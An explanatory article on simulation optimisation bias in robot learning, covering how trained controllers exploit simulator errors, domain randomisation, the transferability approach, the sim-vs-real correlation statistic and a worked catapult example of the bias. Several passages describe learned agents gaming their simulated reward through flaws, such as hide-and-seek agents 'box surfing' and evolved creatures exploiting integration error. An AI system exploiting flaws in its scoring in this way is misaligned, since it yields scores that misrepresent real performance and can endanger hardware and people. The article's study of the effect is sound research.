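# Simulation optimisation bias: how policies exploit errors in a simulator, and how randomised simulators are used against it

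## Training a robot controller in simulation

Simulation optimisation bias is the overestimate of a robot controller's performance that results when engineers train the controller in a simulator and then judge it by its simulated score. Training keeps whichever behaviour scores best. Some behaviours score well because they suit the robot and others because of errors in the simulator, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. A behaviour that depends on those errors may do nothing useful on the real robot, or may break it. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace this concern back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 1992. A common remedy is to train on many slightly different simulators instead of one.

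### A ball on a plate

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simple laboratory device made by Quanser. A ball rests on a flat plate, and two servo motors tilt the plate, one for each direction. The controller must bring the ball to the middle and keep it there. Five hundred times a second, it receives eight numbers: the angles of the two motor shafts, the two coordinates of the ball, and the rate at which each of those four is changing. It sends back two numbers, the voltages for the motors.

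The policy is the rule that turns the eight numbers into the two. Here it is a small neural network with two layers of 16 units and roughly 450 adjustable weights. θ stands for all the weights together.

One attempt at the task is a trial, or rollout. The ball starts somewhere off-centre and the policy runs for 2,000 steps, four seconds in all. At each step a formula gives a reward between 0.0001 and 1, close to 1 when the ball lies still in the middle and the motors need little voltage, and lower as the ball strays. The return is the sum of these rewards over the trial. Muratore and colleagues discount later rewards slightly, by a factor γ = 0.999 per step, so that

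return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ¹⁹⁹⁹r₁₉₉₉

where r₀ is the reward at the first step. The last step then counts for about 14% as much as the first, and a flawless trial earns about 865 rather than 2,000. Starting positions and sensor noise differ from trial to trial, so the quantity worth maximising is the average return, written J(θ) for the policy with weights θ.

Policy search means looking for a good θ. The algorithm starts from random weights, runs a batch of trials with some randomness in the actions, adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high returns more likely, and repeats. This is reinforcement learning. Muratore and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has long been the default algorithm for robots trained in simulation. PPO needs no equations describing the robot. It learns from the states, actions and rewards recorded in the trials, and reinforces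 whatever raises the return.

### Why the trials happen in a computer

Real trials are slow and expensive. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) gives the example of RT-1, a robot-control model trained on about 130,000 demonstrations that took 13 robots 17 months to collect. Learning by trial and error takes even more data. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) estimates that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn to walk, which would mean months of continuous running on hardware. During that time parts would wear, and someone would have to stand by to pick the robot up when it fell. Even the ball-and-plate task takes many trials. With the settings of Muratore and colleagues, training a first policy takes 400 updates, each using ten trials on each of five simulated versions of the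 device. On a real device, those 20,000 trials would take about 22 hours of balancing, not counting the time to put the ball back.

A simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, faster than real time, and a simulated fall does no damage. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid walking policies in 15 minutes on a single graphics card and ran them on real robots. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (November 2026) cut the training time for walking on rough terrain to 0.77 minutes on four larger cards, not counting start-up, though they have so far tested the result only in simulation.

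The speed of simulation also has a drawback, because a search that tries more candidate behaviours is more likely to find one that the simulator scores too highly.

### Three ways for a simulator to be wrong

A simulator is a set of equations plus a procedure for stepping them forward in time. For one motor of the ball balancer the equation is

shaft acceleration = (A·V − B·ω) / J

where V is the voltage, ω the speed of the shaft, A the turning force per volt, B the damping and J the inertia that the motor has to turn (a different quantity from the average return J(θ)). Further equations carry the motion of the shaft to the plate and from the plate to the ball. The program works out the accelerations, moves everything forward by a small time step, here 0.002 seconds, and starts again.

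Domain parameters are the quantities in such equations, including masses, lengths, friction coefficients, motor efficiencies and delays. Muratore and colleagues vary 21 of them for the ball balancer. A domain is one version of the world, with every parameter fixed. The real device is also a domain, but nobody knows its parameters exactly, and the equations only approximate it.

In their review, Muratore and colleagues attribute simulator errors to inaccurate parameter values, omitted physics and dividing continuous time into steps. The ball and plate example can show how training might exploit each kind of error.

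A policy can exploit wrong parameter values in a simulator. Suppose the simulator assumes a gearbox that passes on all of the motor's effort, while the real one passes on 60%. A voltage that tips the simulated plate in time to catch the ball then tips the real plate too late. The reward also slightly penalises voltage, so training favours commands only just strong enough for the simulated motor. Muratore (2019), in *Quantifying the Transferability of Sim-to-Real Control Policies*, deliberately introduced such errors, training one policy with motors and gearboxes that were too efficient and another with a ball and plate that were too large, then running both on the normal device. Careful measurement of the parameters made the task learnable with plain PPO, but the policy remained sensitive to changes such as a different ball. Not every wrong value can be exploited. A ball's mass, for example,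 has no effect on how fast it rolls down a fixed slope.

Structural error, where the simulator omits some physics, is harder to deal with because no parameter setting can correct it. For example, gears have backlash, a little play between the teeth, so a motor that reverses direction turns through a gap before the plate follows. In a simulator without backlash, a policy can hold the ball almost perfectly still by switching tiny voltages back and forth hundreds of times a second. On the device, this may only rattle the teeth inside the gap while the ball drifts off. Muratore and colleagues approximate backlash with a dead zone, in which their simulator sets any voltage between two measured thresholds to zero. This helps by representing the missing mechanism with two parameters, but it is still an approximation, because real backlash depends on which side of the gap the teeth last touched,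 while the dead zone depends only on the current voltage.

Many simulators also treat a motor as a perfect source of force, but a real motor responds with a lag. According to Bao and colleagues, neglecting this lag often produces policies that are too aggressive or badly timed. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) add that simulators rarely include batteries, whose voltage drops under load and weakens the robot.

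The last source is numerical, and it would remain even if every equation and every parameter were right. Take a policy that tilts the plate in proportion to the ball's distance from the centre and ignores the ball's speed. With no friction and a plate that responds at once, the ball rolls back and forth for ever, say once a second. Now simulate it with backward Euler, a standard stepping method that computes each move from the forces at the end of the step. For a swinging motion of angular frequency ω (2π per second here) and a time step Δt, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

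1 / (1 + ω²Δt²)

With a coarse step of 0.02 seconds, the factor is about 0.984, and about 4% of the energy is left after a four-second trial. The simulated ball comes nearly to rest even though the policy never brakes it, so training would do little to favour a policy that does. A step of 0.002 seconds reduces the error, but only about 73% of the energy remains after four seconds, when the true figure is 100%.

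Forward Euler, which uses the forces at the start of the step, errs in the opposite direction and adds energy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes, describes a well-known instance from the 1990s, when Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures. Some of them twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated integration error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

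*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends a quick check for this kind of flaw, which is to replay a sample of successful behaviours with a smaller time step or tighter solver settings and discard those that no longer succeed. This check does not detect modelling errors such as an incorrect gearbox efficiency or omitted backlash.

### Doing worse, and winning by mistake

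The reality gap is the mismatch between a simulator and the real machine, though people also use the term loosely for the loss of performance that the mismatch causes. Aljalbout and colleagues separately name this loss the performance gap and define it as the absolute difference between a policy's average return in simulation and its average return in reality. A performance gap can arise in two different ways.

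An engineer can tune a simple controller by hand on the real ball balancer and then run it in the simulator. The real and simulated scores will differ, but the simulator played no part in choosing the controller, so there is no particular reason to expect its errors to raise the simulated score. There is such a reason when a policy comes from a search inside the simulator, because the search selects it for a high simulated score, and the simulator's errors can contribute to that score.

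A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose many policies would all earn a return of 600 on the real device, and a simulator misjudges each one independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50. A policy chosen at random will score 600 in simulation on average. The best scorer out of ten will average about 677, and the best out of a thousand about 762. The policies are equally good and the simulator is right on average, so selection alone makes that last score about 162 too high. Real policy search is messier, since neighbouring policies share errors and some policies really are better, but selection still biases the winner's score upward.

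If policies merely perform slightly worse on the robot than in simulation, a higher simulated score still suggests a better policy, and further training is worthwhile. If the search has found an error in the simulator to exploit, further training can raise the simulated score while the real one falls. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a statistic that can help distinguish these cases, the correlation between several policies' scores in simulation and their scores on the robot. A value near +1 means that the simulator ranks policies properly, even if all its scores are too high. A value near zero means that simulated improvements are a poor guide to real ones. Computing the correlation requires real trials. Exploiting an error can also be dangerous, because a policy that depends on forces the real machine does not produce can move unexpectedly near people.

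### Many simulators instead of one

Domain randomisation is the usual defence. Instead of committing to one set of domain parameters, the engineer chooses a range or distribution for each, and training draws new values from it again and again, typically at the start of a trial. For the ball balancer, Muratore and colleagues draw the gearbox efficiency from between 0.6 and 1.0, for instance, and the delay before a command takes effect from between 0 and 30 time steps, or up to 0.06 seconds. The aim of training becomes

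J(θ) = E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)]

Here θ is the policy's weights, as before, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is one complete set of domain parameters, or one domain. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's average return in that domain. E_ξ is the probability-weighted average over all domains the chosen distribution can produce, and J(θ) is the resulting overall score. A policy that relies on a perfectly efficient gearbox now does badly in most of its trials, so training drops it. According to *Physical AI*, legged robots trained this way, often with a motor model learned from real measurements, now routinely walk without further training on hardware, but object-handling tasks usually still need some real data. The method is limited to varying things the simulator has parameters for, and somebody has to choose the ranges.

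Randomising the simulator reduces overfitting to its errors but does not remove it. Training can use only a finite sample of simulators, or domains, and a policy can fit the peculiarities of five of them much as it can fit those of one. Simulation optimisation bias, in its formal sense, measures this effect. It is the expected best score on a finite sample of domains, minus the best average score that any policy could reach over the whole distribution.

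Researchers working on this problem need to know how much of a policy's simulated score carries over to the real robot, and when they can safely stop training. The simulated score cannot settle the second question, because it keeps rising with training whether or not the policy would work better on the robot. Frequent tests on the robot could settle it, but simulation was meant to avoid that expense. Muratore wrote in 2019 that the usual practice was to train for a very long time, try the policy on the real system, and start over if it did badly.

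## Walking robots whose best simulated gaits failed in reality

Researchers in evolutionary robotics met this problem well before 2019. They usually use an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidate controllers, keeps the better ones, alters them at random and repeats. The search nearly always runs in a simulator, and the best controllers it finds often do badly on the real robot. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) studied a robot so simple that they could map how it walks under almost every controller setting, both in simulation and in reality.

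### Eight motors and two numbers

The robot is a small quadruped built from a Bioloid kit, with two motors in each leg. The controller senses nothing. Each motor simply swings back and forth along a sine curve, and two numbers between 0 and 1, p₁ and p₂, fix all eight curves. At time t, motor i should stand at the angle

α(i, t) = 75° · dir(i) · p₁ − 75° · p₂ · sin(2πt − φ(i))

The first number sets how far the legs lean from their neutral position, and the second sets how widely they swing. The term dir(i) is +1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, so the diagonal pairs lean in opposite directions. The term φ(i) makes the lower motor of each leg lag a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. A gait's score, or fitness, is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

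Mouret and colleagues ran the evolutionary algorithm ten times in Bullet, a general-purpose physics engine, and tested the best gait from each run on the robot. These gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm in reality, a loss of about two thirds. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm in reality, so at least one of the ten must have walked more than 800 mm on the real robot while others managed a fraction of that, even though all ten had performed about equally well in simulation.

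To find where the simulated scores were wrong, the researchers ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, about 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator. They then mapped distance against p₁ and p₂ for each set. The simulated map has four main peaks. The real map is noisier but seems to have only one, which overlaps the simulated peaks in a single small region. Gaits in the top left corner of the map score very well in simulation but very badly on the robot.

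The best possible distance was about 1,500 mm on both the simulated and the real map, so the simulator did not overestimate distances uniformly. It gave high scores to some gaits that did poorly in reality, and a search that climbs towards high scores could end on any of several such false peaks. Many other gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, which is about as good as gaits tuned by hand, but nothing in the search favoured them.

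### Why the winners rely on bad physics

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010), in *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers*, had already hypothesised that the best solutions in simulation often rely on badly simulated phenomena, especially the most dynamic ones, so that a high simulated score and good transfer tend to conflict. The later paper attributes the quadruped's poor transfer to two causes. The simulator's contact model is too crude to capture how feet slip, and fast gaits spend much of their time off balance, where a small error in the forces grows into a large error in the motion.

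The maps fit this account well, but they only show where simulator and robot disagree. The researchers attributed the disagreement to slippage but did not test that explanation separately. A similar pattern appeared on a much larger two-legged robot with a simulator that its users considered high-fidelity. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Learn High-Level Policies on the ATRIAS Biped* (2018) reports that the highest-scoring simulated controllers often exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and tended to fail on the hardware.

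Researchers can trace a false advantage more easily when the whole experiment stays inside a computer, because they can inspect the code that produced it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an example from Nick Cheney's work on soft robots. To save computing time, Cheney's simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. With such long steps, their bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong corrective force. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team had to increase the damping at ground contact, raise the minimum body size and change the time-step rule.

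In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) described an exploit that took much longer to appear. They trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no further strategies. But after 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents apply a force to their own bodies even when they weren't touching the ground, and any box they were gripping moved with them. A person standing on a crate can't move it this way, because they have nothing outside the crate to push against.

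Strictly speaking, this flaw, which had existed since the first game, was in how the researchers had defined the agents' actions, not in the physics engine's equations. Baker and colleagues say their agents also exploited inaccuracies in the physics.

### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Mouret and colleagues' method, the transferability approach, uses a few trials on the real robot to learn which gaits are simulated accurately, and steers the search towards those. They doubted that a better simulator could ever be enough, so they left theirs as it was.

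To measure how well the simulator predicts a gait, the researchers run the gait in simulation and on the robot, compare the two paths of the robot's centre point by point, and add up the squared distances between them. A small total means that the simulator predicted the gait well, even if the gait itself is poor. For example, a gait that shuffles on the spot in the same way in both has a total of zero. The transferability function assigns such an agreement score to every possible gait, including those that nobody has run on the robot.

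Computing that function exactly would take a real trial for every gait, so the method estimates it. The simulator supplies three numbers to describe each gait, namely the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its heading at the end. The estimate for an untested gait is then an average over the tested ones, with the most similar counting most. This is inverse distance weighting, which in its common form is

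predicted mismatch = (m₁/d₁² + m₂/d₂² + …) / (1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + …)

where m₁ is the measured mismatch of the first tested gait and d₁ is the difference between its description and that of the new gait. Suppose that one tested gait had a mismatch of 0.1 and lies at distance 1 from the new gait, while another had a mismatch of 0.9 and lies at distance 3. The prediction is (0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.18, close to the nearer neighbour.

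The search now has two objectives, a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch. Mouret and colleagues used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that favours candidates no other candidate beats on both objectives. It therefore keeps a range of gaits, from fast ones with a large predicted mismatch to slower ones with a small mismatch. The population held 40 gaits and evolved for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the researchers ran the gait that differed most from the rest of the population on the robot and used the result to update the mismatch estimate. By then the population had moved towards high simulated scores, so the real trials tested gaits that the search might choose. At the end, they picked the gait with the longest simulated distance among those above a chosen level of transferability.

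All this used about ten real trials. Mouret and colleagues argue that using those trials to learn the real distance directly would be harder than learning which gaits will not transfer. Predicting how far a gait will carry a robot amounts to rebuilding the simulator from ten examples, whereas a crude rule may be enough to predict that a gait will not transfer. For instance, if the simulated robot leaps implausibly high whenever a foot strikes the ground, a threshold on the height of its centre is enough to rule the gait out.

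They compared the approach with several alternatives, running each at least ten times:

- evolving gaits directly on the robot, with 20 real trials
- evolving in simulation and transferring the winner
- transferring the winner and then adjusting it on the robot in ten small steps
- learning a model of the real distance from real trials, by two different methods

The transferability approach gave the longest real distances, by a statistically significant margin, and its gaits covered nearly the same distance in simulation and in reality. Adjusting the best simulated gait on the robot improved it significantly, but it still did much worse than the transferability gaits, presumably because small changes cannot turn a gait that works only in simulation into a very different one that works in reality. Using learned models of distance worked better than simulation alone, but not significantly better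 than evolving gaits directly on the robot.

The method avoids regions where the simulator is wrong, so it gives up any good gaits there. It did not find the 1,500 mm optimum of either map. The test was also easy, as the researchers acknowledge, with only two parameters and many good gaits. A neural network with hundreds of weights can produce far more kinds of behaviour, and two gaits with the same distance, height and heading could differ in the foot slip that matters. Beyond the quadruped, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the approach to a small humanoid, DARwIn-OP, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, and Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) adapted it for damaged robots, whose models of their own bodies are no longer accurate.

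### From a bad command to a broken robot

The quadruped's failed gaits only reduced the distance it travelled, but an exploit can also hide a violent command. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case from 1997, when Robert Feldt was evolving a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Controllers scored higher for putting less stress on the plane and pilot, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the force became too large for the program to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore gave its best scores for low stress to forces that would have been enormous on a real aircraft.

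Not all ordinary modelling errors have this effect. Simulators often underestimate friction, and according to Muratore and colleagues, the resulting commands can be too weak to move the robot. Overestimating friction is more dangerous, because a policy may come to rely on friction to settle its movements and then overshoot on a robot that has less of it.

Delay can turn a correction into a push. Many robot joints work like a spring with a damper: the motor applies a torque of K_p times the distance from the target angle, minus K_d times the speed of the joint. For the knee of the Unitree G1, a humanoid now common in laboratories, *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) lists K_p = 300 and K_d = 6. Suppose the torque arrives τ seconds late while the knee is swinging with angular frequency ω. The spring term now pulls towards where the target was a moment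 ago, which adds a little energy to every swing, and the damper removes less than it should. The two effects cancel when

tan(ωτ) = ω · K_d / K_p

For slow swings this gives a maximum delay of K_d/K_p = 6/300, or 20 milliseconds, and for faster swings the limit is shorter. If the delay is longer than the limit, and ignoring friction in the joint, each swing is larger than the last. The motor loop on this robot runs 500 times a second, so its delay should stay well below the limit. But the policy that gives the loop its targets sends a new one only every 20 milliseconds. If the policy learned to correct wobbles in a simulator without delay, its corrections on the robot can arrive too late in the same way.

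Oscillation also heats the motors. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, while the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Alternating forward and backward torques produce no net movement, but both produce heat, so a knee motor that shakes at full torque warms up about as fast as one that pushes steadily at full torque.

Experiments on humanoids support the early part of this causal chain, in which a wrong motor model leads to poor control. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) compared three policies on a real robot. The policy trained with simulated motors that always delivered the requested torque performed worst and struggled to control the swinging leg. The policy trained with imperfect motors and given their measured current as an extra input was clearly more stable. *AGILE* (2026), which describes a complete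 workflow for training humanoids, lists similar failures during development: errors in modelling motors and contacts, and policies so aggressive that real motors could not follow them. It addressed these with domain randomisation and training penalties for aggressive motions.

Published reports of actual breakages are harder to find. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one of the clearest, describing small humanoids trained in simulation to play football. Dynamic gaits and hard kicks often overloaded the robots' knees as the feet struck the ground or the ball, and gears broke. The researchers added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 newton metres, as calculated by the simulator, after which the knees rarely broke. The simulator had evidently been producing useful information about the impacts already, but simulated gears do not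 break, and nothing in the original reward discouraged the policy from overloading them. The same robots also learned to lean forward as they walked, which made them faster but often tipped the real ones over. A reward for staying within 11.5° of upright helped to correct this problem, which looks more like the quadruped's.

The other, more recent report is *ASAP* (2025), in which researchers trained G1 humanoids to perform athletic movements such as a forward leap of more than a metre. Two robots broke during data collection, which the paper attributes to very dynamic motions that rapidly overheated the joint motors. The researchers had asked for athletic motions, so the breakages are not evidence that a policy had exploited the simulator. Both reports confirm that simulation-trained policies can destroy hardware through violent motion that leads to impact or overheating. Neither documents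 a policy breaking a robot by exploiting a known simulator error.

Most other statements about damage are warnings. Muratore and colleagues write that errors in parameter values can quickly make a system unstable, endangering the robot and the people near it. The papers on SPOTA, a stopping rule for training, say only that damage is possible. Bao and colleagues also warn of catastrophic failures, but in robots that learn by trial and error on the hardware itself. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* reports that, as precautions, the team kept its G1 robot attached to a gantry and checked every motion in simulation first. The simulation check would not catch a motion that succeeds only because of an error in the simulator.

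### Does the simulator pick the right winner?

The quadruped's simulator gave nearly equal scores to gaits of very unequal quality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, turned this kind of failure into a number. Their sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) is the correlation statistic mentioned earlier, applied to a set of policies that researchers test in both worlds. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages, then

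SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Kadian and colleagues tested a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, on driving to a given point in a room it had never seen. They set up a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and scanned each in 3D to make a simulated copy. They trained nine policies, combining three kinds of visual input with three training set-ups. Each policy made five trips in each arrangement, repeated three times, in both the real room and the simulation, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours. To protect the robot, they ended any trip after 40 collisions.

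The first tests used the simulator much as the organisers of a 2019 navigation competition had configured it. The SRCC for success rate was 0.18, as nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The SRCC was higher, at 0.603, for SPL, a measure that also accounts for how direct the route was. Even by that measure, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

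Much of the trouble came from how the simulator handled collisions with walls. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the surface. Simulators and video games often allow this because it makes steering smoother for people. The program then counted the move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. Policies learned to exploit this, and some of their recorded routes were shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot has bump sensors and stops when it touches something.

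Kadian and colleagues scored the same policies in the simulator with sliding on and off, and with different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no random error, raised the SRCC for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875, and cut the number of reversed pairs from nine to five.

The paper says that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, but on the real robot the three policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. The groups also trained with different amounts of random error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. In a separate simulated test in scanned homes and offices, the policies trained with sliding depended on it more. Switching it off cut their average from 0.61 to 0.34, and the other policies' average from 0.63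 to 0.46. Perhaps sliding was less useful in the laboratory room, which had only a few boxy obstacles.

The improved correlations also call for some caution. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 simulator settings and scored it using the same nine policies in the same room. This is again selection on a finite sample, so the setting would probably do somewhat worse with new policies. A high SRCC also applies only to policies like the ones tested. Policies trained further in the corrected simulator could exploit another flaw, and this would not show up in the SRCC until someone ran them on the robot.

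Researchers still use the statistic and now calculate it from more real data. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a set of simulated environments for testing robots in homes and similar spaces, compared its scores for picking up objects with 752 real trials and found a correlation of 0.96. For opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials, the correlation was positive but much less certain.

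## A catapult on Mars or Venus: computing the bias

A statistic like the SRCC requires trials on a real robot, but simulation optimisation bias, in its formal sense, depends only on the simulators. In a small enough problem, a pocket calculator is enough to compute it. Muratore and colleagues invented such a problem in their 2019 paper. A traveller lands at random on either Mars or Venus, in a catapult that is about to fire straight up. The traveller doesn't know which planet it is and can only adjust how far the spring is stretched. The aim is to fly as low as possible.

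### The best setting for both planets

A spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance s stores an energy of ks²/2, and lifting a mass m to a height h against gravity g takes mgh. Here the stretch is θ − x, where θ is the traveller's setting and x is the setting at which that planet's spring is slack. Equating the two energies gives

h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg)

The mass is 1 kg on both planets. The other values differ:

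| Planet | Gravity g (m/s²) | Stiffness k (N/m) | Slack setting x (m) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3.71 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Venus | 8.87 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Each planet is a domain, and the policy is a single number, θ. The return is the negative of the height, so the lowest flight has the highest return.

With these values the height is 134.8(θ − 0.5)² on Mars and 169.1(θ − 1.5)² on Venus. A traveller who knew the planet would leave the spring slack and stay on the ground. Without that knowledge, one setting has to serve for both, and the mean height is

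H(θ) = 0.3 · 134.8(θ − 0.5)² + 0.7 · 169.1(θ − 1.5)² = 40.4(θ − 0.5)² + 118.4(θ − 1.5)²

The lowest point of this curve lies at a weighted average of the two slack settings:

θ* = (40.4 · 0.5 + 118.4 · 1.5) / (40.4 + 118.4) ≈ 1.245

At this setting the traveller flies 74.9 m up on Mars and 11.0 m on Venus, a mean of 30.1 m. No other setting has a lower mean.

### Tuning the catapult on a sample

This calculation averaged over every possible domain, which was easy because there are only two. A robot simulator with 21 adjustable parameters has infinitely many, so training can use only a sample of them. Suppose the traveller also gets a sample of n planets, drawn at random with the probabilities above, and picks the setting with the lowest average height on those n.

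With one sampled planet, the traveller chooses the setting that leaves that planet's spring slack, so the predicted height is 0 m either way. If the sample was Venus, the setting is 1.5 and the true mean height is 40.4 m. If it was Mars, the setting is 0.5 and the true mean height is 118.4 m. Weighting these by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an actual mean of 63.8 m, compared with the predicted 0 m.

Two sampled planets are the same with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the predicted height is then 0 m again. Otherwise the sample has one of each, its best setting is about 1.06, and the predicted height is 37.5 m. The average prediction is therefore 0.42 · 37.5, or about 15.8 m. The mixed sample's prediction is too pessimistic, since the true optimum is 30.1 m. The prediction from any one sample can be too high or too low, and the bias appears only in the average over many samples.

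The same calculation for larger samples gives the following heights in metres, each rounded separately. "Shortfall" is the actual mean minus the predicted mean, and the last two columns split it into parts.

| Sampled planets | Predicted height | Actual mean height | Shortfall | SOB | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 45.5 | 29.8 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
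| 5 | 24.6 | 35.9 | 11.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 29.2 | 31.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

### The two definitions

For a general policy θ, let J(θ) be its average return over the whole distribution of domains, as before, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average return over n sampled domains:

Ĵₙ(θ) = [J(θ, ξ₁) + J(θ, ξ₂) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)] / n

Let θ* be the policy with the highest J, and θₙ the policy with the highest Ĵₙ. A different sample usually leads to a different θₙ, while θ* stays the same. The simulation optimisation bias is

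SOB = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where each maximum is over all policies and E is the average over all the samples of n domains that the engineer might have drawn. For one sampled planet, the expected best score is 0 and the best achievable average score is −30.1, so the SOB is 0 − (−30.1) = 30.1 m.

The optimality gap applies to one particular policy, the candidate θᶜ, and measures how far its average falls below the best achievable one:

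G(θᶜ) = J(θ*) − J(θᶜ)

For instance, the setting 1.5 has a gap of 40.4 − 30.1 = 10.3 m. The table uses the expected gap of the sampled optimum θₙ, averaged over samples.

The SOB and this gap add up to the shortfall. The predicted score of θₙ is max Ĵₙ(θ), and its actual score is J(θₙ). Subtracting one from the other, and inserting J(θ*) with both signs, gives

E[Ĵₙ(θₙ)] − E[J(θₙ)] = (E[Ĵₙ(θₙ)] − J(θ*)) + (J(θ*) − E[J(θₙ)])

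The first bracket is the SOB, and the second is the expected gap. The traveller is disappointed partly because the prediction was better than any setting could achieve, and partly because the chosen setting is worse than the best one.

### Why the bias cannot be negative

Take any one sample of n domains. The best score on it is at least as high as the score of any particular policy on it, including θ*:

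max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*)

Now average both sides over all possible samples. For a policy fixed in advance, a sample average is correct on average, so the right-hand side becomes J(θ*), and

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ J(θ*)

The SOB is the left side minus the right side, so it is at least zero. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function, and a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function.

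The proof requires θ* to be chosen independently of the sample. The sampled optimum θₙ, however, is selected partly because it suits the domains that happened to be in the sample. Its score on them is therefore too high on average, even though nothing is wrong with the simulators or the sampling.

The bias is zero when one policy is the best on every sample. If the springs on Mars and Venus were both slack at a setting of 1.0, the traveller would choose 1.0 every time, predict 0 m and be right, however much the two planets differed in gravity and stiffness. The bias arises because different domains have different best policies, so variation in difficulty alone doesn't add to it.

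### Why more domains reduce it

Suppose a policy scores a, b and c on three sampled domains. Its average over the three is also the average of its averages over the three possible pairs:

(a + b + c)/3 = [(a + b)/2 + (a + c)/2 + (b + c)/2] / 3

Training on all three domains must find one policy that serves all the pairs at once. If each pair could have its own best policy, the average of the three best scores would be at least as high. But each pair, taken alone, is an ordinary random sample of two domains. So the expected best score on three domains cannot exceed the expected best score on two. Leaving out one domain at a time in the same way from a sample of n + 1 gives

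E[max Ĵₙ₊₁(θ)] ≤ E[max Ĵₙ(θ)]

Since J(θ*) does not depend on the sample, the SOB can only fall or stay level as the number of domains grows.

The inequality doesn't give the rate of decline, but in the catapult problem the SOB soon settles to about 27/n metres, where n is the number of sampled planets. Reducing it to 10 cm would take about 270 planets. Random variation between samples shrinks more slowly. With 30 planets, the predicted height varies by about 5 m either way, several times the bias of 0.9 m, so nobody could detect the bias from a single prediction.

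An engineer with a simulator can also avoid relying on a fixed sample, because drawing another simulated system usually takes little computation. A company with thirty months of sales records doesn't have this option. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) studied this approach for controllers of linear systems with quadratic costs, where proofs are feasible. They showed that, given suitable settings, training that draws new systems at every step converges to the best controller for the whole distribution. It also produced better and more consistent controllers than training on a fixed set.

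### Earlier discoveries of the same effect

Economists and engineers found this bias long before roboticists did. K. C. Brown wrote a note in 1974 on bias in revenue estimates for investment projects, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler cite in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. In 1989 Benjamin Hobbs and Ann Hepenstal asked, in the title of a paper on water resources, whether optimisation is optimistically biased. According to Muratore and colleagues, they proved that it is for linear programs (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) when the objective's estimated coefficients contain errors, even if the estimates are not systematically too high or too low. Hobbs and Hepenstal also demonstrated the bias in a nonlinear problem.

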